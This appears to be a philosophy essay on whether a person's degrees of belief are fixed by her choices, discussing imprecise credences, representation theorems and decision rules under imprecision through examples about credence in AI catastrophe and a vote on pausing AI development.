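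We could represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions that all give red 1/3 but give blue values ranging from 0 to 2/3. No single function in this set explains her choices, whereas every function in Hájek and Smithson's set explains the person's choices when paired with the right utilities. Katie Steele pointed out that Ellsberg's pattern also counts against a hidden exact credence, since a person who had one but couldn't introspect it would still bet in a way that some exact credence explains. But the experimental evidence is less clear. Some studies have found the pattern to be rarer than people usually assume, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people may avoid the unknown colors because they suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

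Another sign of an imprecise credence is that small improvements don't settle a person's choices. Suppose Ruth can't decide whether to give $1,000 to an AI safety organization or to a children's hospital. If she is indifferent, her employer could get her to choose the hospital by offering to add $10 to that gift. If she is undecided because her credence in AI catastrophe is imprecise, the extra $10 may make no difference. Tied interpretations that agree about all her preferences can't explain this, because on each of them she either already prefers one gift or is indifferent and should respond to the $10.

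Ruth's preferences are then incomplete, so the standard representation theorems don't apply to them directly. Mark Kaplan solved this by considering every consistent way of filling in the missing preferences. Each way yields a probability function and a utility function, and the set of probability functions represents her beliefs. Mahtani (2018), in *The dispositional account of credence*, uses a more complicated model, a set of sets of credence functions, but argues that her account is simpler because it faithfully depicts the choice dispositions that determine a person's credences.

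A set built in Kaplan's way doesn't show why the preferences are missing. Ruth may have judged that her evidence is too weak to support any, or she may never have thought about AI safety and the hospital together. An interpreter could find out which by considering whether she would form a stable preference after an afternoon's reflection, without learning anything new. If she would, her indecision was not a response to the evidence.

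The two kinds of range can also occur separately. Statistics on asteroid impacts are much better than any evidence about superhuman AI, so Ruth has less reason to adopt an imprecise credence in extinction by asteroid. But an interpreter who relied only on her choices would have as much trouble determining that credence as her credence in AI catastrophe, because nothing she could buy would be worth having after either event.

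### The case for a hidden credence

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma for interpretivists assumes that there is a fact about what people believe. They allow that some beliefs may be inexact. If Karla has an indeterminate degree of belief that it will rain, they say, the true interpretation of her will reflect that. But if her beliefs are determinate, and the physical facts and the principles of interpretation fit other beliefs equally well, then the interpretivist has failed to explain what makes her beliefs what they are. He can't answer by declaring beliefs indeterminate wherever his interpretations tie, because he would then be using his theory to decide which facts it has to explain.

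This objection is most persuasive when a person has a firm opinion. Suppose Ruth is sure that AI catastrophe is less likely than a fair coin landing heads. Her preferences may still fit a credence of 55%. A theory that counted only preferences would then imply that there is no fact about whether she thinks catastrophe is less likely than heads, and it is much more plausible that the theory is wrong.

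Eriksson and Hájek attacked the connection between credence and preference more directly. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountains he is looking at but is indifferent between all things, so he prefers no bet to any other. If such a monk is possible, credences can't consist in preferences. Eriksson and Hájek proposed taking degree of belief as a primitive concept, one we understand but can't define in other terms.

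Interpretivists who follow Lewis can reply that the monk can have a credence because he is in a state that typically guides the choices of people who want something, just as a paralyzed person can be in pain without showing it. We might also ask what the monk would do if he came to want something, such as to reach a particular mountain. The example is still a serious problem for anyone who looks only at a person's own preferences, because every credence function fits total indifference.

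Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected that even if certain credences represent a person's preferences perfectly, it doesn't follow that she has those credences, or any. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson agree that a representation theorem can't show that she has them without the further claim that decision theory describes what it is to have beliefs and desires. Interpretivists accept that claim, so they need an argument for it besides the theorem.

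Lyle Zynda had shown in 2000 why such an argument matters. Take a person who maximizes expected utility with probabilities *p*, and define a new measure of belief:

b(X) = 9 × p(X) + 1

Zynda's measure, b = 9p + 1, runs from 1 for impossibility to 10 for certainty. A credence of 10% becomes 1.9 and one of 20% becomes 2.8. If the two possibilities exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is 30%, which becomes 3.7 rather than 4.7, the sum of 1.9 and 2.8. The new measure therefore breaks the laws of probability. But if we weight each utility by b − 1 instead of by p, every option's total is multiplied by nine, so the person's preferences stay the same. We can't tell from her preferences whether she "really" has probabilities and maximizes expected utility, or has Zynda's degrees of belief and follows a different rule.

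An interpretivist can accept Zynda's example more easily than the choice between 10% and 55%. In Zynda's example, a fixed formula converts one measure into the other without changing the order of anyone's credences, so Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius fits. The Bolker-Jeffrey formula can reverse that order, which no change of scale can do.

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, describes three views of credences. They could be theoretical posits that help to explain behavior without being real mental states, mental states that don't reduce to any others, or thoughts about probability. He defends the last view. On this view, if Amy has a credence of 50% that her package has arrived, she thinks that this is 50% probable on the evidence. One attraction of the view is that it lets us explain complicated thoughts of this kind by their content, without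 inventing a new kind of attitude for every combination. For example, Amy might think the package is 50% likely to have arrived if her mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost it.

The standard objection is that a person's credence can differ from what she thinks the evidence supports. Suppose Amy learns that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of an enormous prime number is 1 or 3. She knows the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that the definition of the number logically implies which. So she thinks the probability on her evidence is either 0% or 100%. But she hasn't done the calculation, and her credence is 50%. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting something means relying on it in a particular context to decide what to do, without being committed to its truth.

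If Lennertz is right, the figure in Ruth's credence is part of what she thinks, and an interpreter can't raise it merely by lowering the stakes. If Ruth thinks that her evidence makes catastrophe 10% likely, her credence would be 10% even if it affected none of her choices. An interpretivist can still ask what gives her thought the content "10% likely", and will probably appeal to how she uses the words and reasons with them. The view also doesn't guarantee everyone an exact credence. If Ruth has only ever thought that catastrophe is possible but unlikely, her thoughts may not contain a number.

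### Is a wide range a reason to reject interpretivism?

We should expect a wide range for someone like Ruth, who has never settled on a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what credence someone should have that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080, and why it should be 0.75 and not 0.7497. A realist who insists that Ruth's credence is exactly 12.4% faces a similar question, because it is hard to see what would make that number correct if she would do, say and think the same things at 12.5%. The realist can answer that credence is primitive and needs no explanation. That sounds reasonable for the difference between confidence and doubt, but not for a tenth of a percentage point.

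Schwarz thinks it plausible that whatever grounds our degrees of belief fits a range of probability functions. He adds that such a range might help explain why people are sometimes reluctant and inconsistent when making decisions. If Ruth's answers would vary from day to day, no single number describes her opinion as well as the range does.

A realist can agree with this. Credences can be inner states that exist independently of interpretation without being exact, just as a cloud exists independently of our maps without having an exact edge. So we can't use Ruth's range to decide between realism and interpretivism. It does count against combining realism with the assumption that everyone has an exact credence in everything.

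Interpretivism faces a harder test with someone who has thought carefully about the subject. Suppose a researcher called Nadia has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% for years. She gives the same figure to colleagues and to strangers, uses it in her calculations, and considers catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. An interpretivist who counts only choices as evidence may have to say that her credence could be anything from 1% to 91%, as the earlier table of Bolker-Jeffrey interpretations allows. If so, that would be a very good reason to reject his view.

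Lewis and Davidson do not, because each has further principles. Davidson can appeal to what Nadia means by "likely" when she talks about the bag of balls. On Lewis's theory, charity counts against interpretations that give her unreasonable credences. If an interpreter doubles her odds of catastrophe, her credence rises only from 10% to 18%. But if she considers catastrophe and drawing the black ball equally likely, the interpreter must also give her a credence of 18% that she will draw one particular ball out of ten, which no sensible person who knew the number of balls would have.

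Hattiangadi and Stefánsson could object that the interpretivist is choosing principles to get the answer he already expects. He can reply that people relied on these principles to understand one another long before anyone proved a representation theorem. But this reply helps only where the principles narrow the range of credences. They can do so for Nadia because she has a settled view of how likely catastrophe is compared with a particular draw from a bag. Ruth has never made such a comparison and, if asked, might choose a bag of ten balls one day and a bag of four the next.

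## Does the indeterminacy matter for decisions and forecasts?

If two interpretations agree about all of Ruth's preferences, not knowing which is correct can't lead her to a wrong decision, because the same option has the highest expected utility under both. Learning more about AI doesn't change this, as long as she would update on the evidence in the same way under both. The difference matters when someone uses her credence without her utilities, for instance to score her as a forecaster.

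### The same choice at 5% and 50%

In an earlier example, Ruth could take a long trip by giving up part of her pension. Suppose the trip is worth 20 units more to her than saving if AI wipes out humanity before she retires, and 3 units less if it doesn't. On one interpretation, her credence in extinction is 5%. On another, it is 50%, but the trip is worth only 20/19 units (about 1.05) more than saving if extinction happens. She then reads an article that is four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't.

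| Credence in extinction | Expected gain from going | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before the article | 1.00 | 2.85 | Save |
| 50%, before the article | 0.53 | 1.50 | Save |
| 17%, after the article | 3.48 | 2.48 | Go |
| 80%, after the article | 0.84 | 0.60 | Go |

The article changes her decision on both interpretations. It multiplies the odds of extinction by four on each, so the difference in stakes still offsets the difference in odds. These two interpretations agree only about choices that don't affect the risk, but pairs related by the Bolker-Jeffrey formula also agree about preventive choices. For a person's own decisions, "only the product of the two matters," as Grant and Karni (2002) write of probability and utility in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*

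### Using Ruth's credence without her utilities

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, a credence of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 50% scores 0.25. Whether Ruth is a good forecaster therefore depends on which interpretation of her credence we score.

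Tournaments avoid this problem by scoring the number a forecaster submits, but submitting a number is another choice. Suppose Ruth has to pay a fine proportional to her Brier score, and a dollar would be worth only 1/19 as much to her after a catastrophe. If her credence is 50%, she should submit 5%, because she cares much more about the fine if there is no catastrophe. If her credence is 5% and a dollar is always worth the same to her, she should also submit 5%. And if nothing would matter to her after extinction, she should submit 0% even if she is almost certain it will happen. A forecast is better evidence of a forecaster's credence if she simply wants to be honest and has no stake in her score.

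Averaging credences raises the same difficulty. Suppose a newspaper averages Ruth's credence with those of four other people, who are at 2%, 8%, 10% and 20%. The average is 9% if Ruth's credence is 5%, and 18% if it is 50%. The median moves less, from 8% to 10%. If the other four people's preferences don't fix their credences either, the average has no definite value until the newspaper puts all five people on the same scale.

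The difference can also matter to someone who trusts Ruth's judgment but has other values. Her brother never thinks about AI, so he decides to rely on her credence. He is considering a safeguard that would cost him 100 units and halve the risk of a catastrophe in which he would lose 1,000 units. At a credence of 5%, its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 units, so he should refuse it. At 50%, the benefit is 250 units, so he should buy it. Knowing what Ruth would do in his place doesn't help him, because he can't adjust for how her stakes differ from his without knowing hers.

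If the two interpretations really fit Ruth equally well, an interpretivist has to tell the brother that neither figure is the right one to use. So other people have a practical reason to care about Ruth's words and evidence, which may favor one credence even if her preferences don't.

### A vote on pausing AI

Credences of 5% and 30% can also both fit Ruth's behavior only because she has made few relevant choices. In that case, they may lead to different decisions when she faces a new one. Suppose she values avoiding catastrophe at ten years' income on both interpretations, and her country holds a referendum on pausing AI development. She thinks a pause would remove a quarter of the risk, but would cost each person 0.3 years' income through slower growth and delayed medical advances. Its expected benefit to her is

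- at 5%: 0.05 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.125 years' income
- at 30%: 0.30 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.75 years' income

She should vote against the pause if her credence in catastrophe is 5% and for it if her credence is 30%. At 12%, the expected gain and loss from a pause are equal. Her vote will probably not decide the result, but that reduces the expected gain and loss in the same proportion. If she has these utilities and is already disposed to vote for the pause, her credence is not 5%, even if the referendum never takes place.

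Grant and Karni describe someone who loses money by overlooking a difference of this kind. A concert producer hires an advertising agent, who can run a narrow campaign or a wide one. They both think high, moderate and low demand are equally likely with the narrow campaign. The wide campaign takes more effort but rules out low demand. The agent secretly envies the producer, so the same payment is worth 1.5 times as much to him when demand is moderate as when it is high, and 2.5 times as much when it is low. The producer infers his credences from his bets, assuming that money is worth the same to him whatever the demand. She concludes that his credence in low demand is 50%, when it is actually one third.

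She then offers him $16 if demand is moderate or high, and nothing if it is low. She calculates that this is just enough to make the wide campaign worth his effort. But he thinks he is likely to be paid even after a narrow campaign, so he runs that one. Her expected profit is about $99 instead of the $134 she had counted on. In a second version, envy doesn't distort the agent's bets, so the producer gets his credences right. She still offers the wrong payment, because she doesn't realize that he enjoys seeing her do badly.

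The two interpretations of the agent in the first version imply the same bets, but not all the same choices. At a payment of $17, a credence of 50% in low demand would make the wide campaign strictly better for him, but he would run the narrow one. An interpretivist can therefore agree that the producer got the agent's credences wrong.

### What the decision rules recommend

Ruth may have no settled disposition about the referendum, so every credence from 5% to 30% is still possible. She could try one of the decision rules that philosophers and economists have proposed for people with imprecise credences. The rules differ more clearly if the ballot also includes a short pause, which would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.2 years' income. The table gives her expected loss, in years' income, from each option, including the cost of the pause.

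| Option | Credence 5% | Credence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Short pause | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| Long pause | 0.675 | 2.55 |

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares a set of probability functions to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. On the most permissive version of this idea, Ruth may choose an option unless another is better on every function in the set. All three options pass this test, even the short pause, which is better than no pause at 30% and better than the long pause at 5%.

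Isaac Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one function, and then applies further tests that depend on the person's values. The short pause fails the first test, because having no pause is best below 12% and the long pause is best above it. That test leaves Ruth free to choose either of those.

Another rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad, which maximizes the minimum expected utility. For Ruth, that is the long pause. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin apply this rule only to credence functions the person considers reliable enough. If Ruth disregarded every credence above 10%, the largest expected losses would be 1 for no pause, 1.1 for the short pause and 1.05 for the long one, so she would vote against any pause. Her vote therefore depends on where the range ends. Carr objects that if vague evidence can't justify an exact credence,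 it can't justify an exact endpoint either. Carr suggests instead that Ruth could have an exact credence and be uncertain whether it is the one she ought to have.

*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* applies the supervaluationist rule to choices. If an option is permissible on some functions and not on others, it is indeterminate whether the person may choose it. For Ruth, this applies to both the long pause and no pause, while the short pause is definitely wrong. This plausibly describes her situation, but it doesn't help her decide how to vote.

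Ruth's utilities may be as unsettled as her credences. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, points out that a utility can be imprecise because someone lacks experience, and that reflection can't make up for this. Nobody has experienced human extinction. But if all the remaining interpretations agree about every preference, and Ruth keeps each credence with the utilities that belong to it, she doesn't need any of these rules.

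### Refusing a sure gain

Elga argues that there is no good rule for acting on imprecise credences. He imagines two bets on a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose Ruth is offered both. She would lose $10 on Bet A if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. She would win $15 on Bet B if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. She knows that she will decide on A and then immediately on B, cares only about the money, and won't change her mind about the weather in between. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever happens.

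With an exact credence in rain, she would accept A if the credence were below 60% and B if it were above 40%, so she would always take at least one. But if her credence covers the range from 10% to 80%, permissive rules like Levi's allow her to refuse A and then B. Elga considers this irrational because she could see in advance that accepting both would leave her better off.

Stricter rules have other problems. Ruth could bet according to the midpoint of her range, which is 45%, and accept both bets. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would have to be worth exactly $45 to her. If her evidence is too vague for an exact credence, an exact price looks just as suspicious. Another proposal is that refusing A narrows her credence to between 60% and 80%, so that she will accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho could make her confident of rain, although her choice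 of clothes isn't evidence about the weather. A third proposal is that refusing B is irrational only after she has refused A. Elga replies that the amounts she could win or lose on B are the same either way, and money is all she cares about here.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximizing minimum expected utility. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that this rule escapes his objection. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain runs from 0 to 1, and she predicts what she will do about B before deciding on A. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $10, and she will gain nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, and the two together guarantee her $5. So under the rule, she should accept both.

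The same rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid learning something relevant. A puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how. Someone takes a fair coin and a claim that Ruth knows nothing about. He writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Then he paints over the original markings and tosses the coin. Before Ruth looks, her credence in heads is 50%. If she sees the claim facing up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true. Her credence in the claim runs from 0 to 1, so her credence in heads now does too. The same happens if she sees the negation.

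Before she looks, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50 to her. After she looks, its lowest expected value is a loss of $10, so she would refuse it. She should therefore pay up to $2.50 to place the bet without looking, which is hardly more sensible than refusing Elga's two bets.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply differently in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. They think a good rule may allow Ruth to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the objection that Elga's reasoning would also imply that any two goods are comparable.

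Whoever is right about imprecise credences, Elga's objection doesn't apply to ties between interpretations that agree about all of Ruth's preferences. If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, refusing A requires a credence in rain of at least 60%, and refusing B requires one of at most 40%. No interpretation on which she values money this way can explain both refusals. Each of the tied interpretations explains everything she does, so she would accept at least one of the bets.

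### Can a credence read off choices guide them?

Suppose Ruth asks herself how likely a catastrophe is because she wants to vote sensibly in the referendum. According to an interpretivist who counts only choices, her credence is whatever best rationalizes her choices, including how she would vote. She would then have to know how she would vote to find out her credence, but she wanted the credence to help her decide how to vote.

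In "Should you go with your best guess?", Anthony defines credences as the weights we give to possibilities according to how plausible they seem, and which we deliberately use in our decisions. Anthony distinguishes these weights from the odds at which a person would bet, and from any probabilities that merely rationalize her behavior. Ruth might vote for the pause because she thinks it unfair to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, without having decided how large the risk is. An interpreter who inferred from her vote that her credence was above 12% would be mistaken.

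An interpretivist can avoid this mistake by considering more than the vote. Moderately reassuring news about AI would change Ruth's mind if she were voting out of fear, but it might not if she were voting out of fairness. The interpretivist can also answer the charge of circularity in the case of Nadia, the researcher who has put the risk at 10% for years. Her calculations, remarks and other dispositions support that figure before anyone announces a referendum, so she can rely on it when she votes.

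Lewis has a further answer, at least if he identifies credences with inner states, as Elliott reads him. The state that stores a number in Lewis's calculator helps produce the answer on the display. In the same way, Ruth's credence can help cause her vote even if it counts as a credence of 10% only because of its typical causes and effects.

Ruth also doesn't have to interpret herself before deliberating. To decide how dangerous AI is, she would think about what she has read and how far to trust it, not about her own dispositions. The interpreter can then use her conclusion and her reasoning as further evidence about her credence.

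These answers are less helpful if nothing has yet settled whether Ruth's credence is 5% or 30%, because she then has no definite credence to rely on. Lennertz, following Sarah Moss, argues that someone with an imprecise credence can accept a precise claim about probability in order to make a decision, without believing it. Ruth could accept that the chance of catastrophe is 15%, vote for the long pause, and have no firmer opinion the next day. If she kept using 15% in her other decisions and gave that figure when asked, an interpreter would begin to have good reason to ascribe that credence to her.
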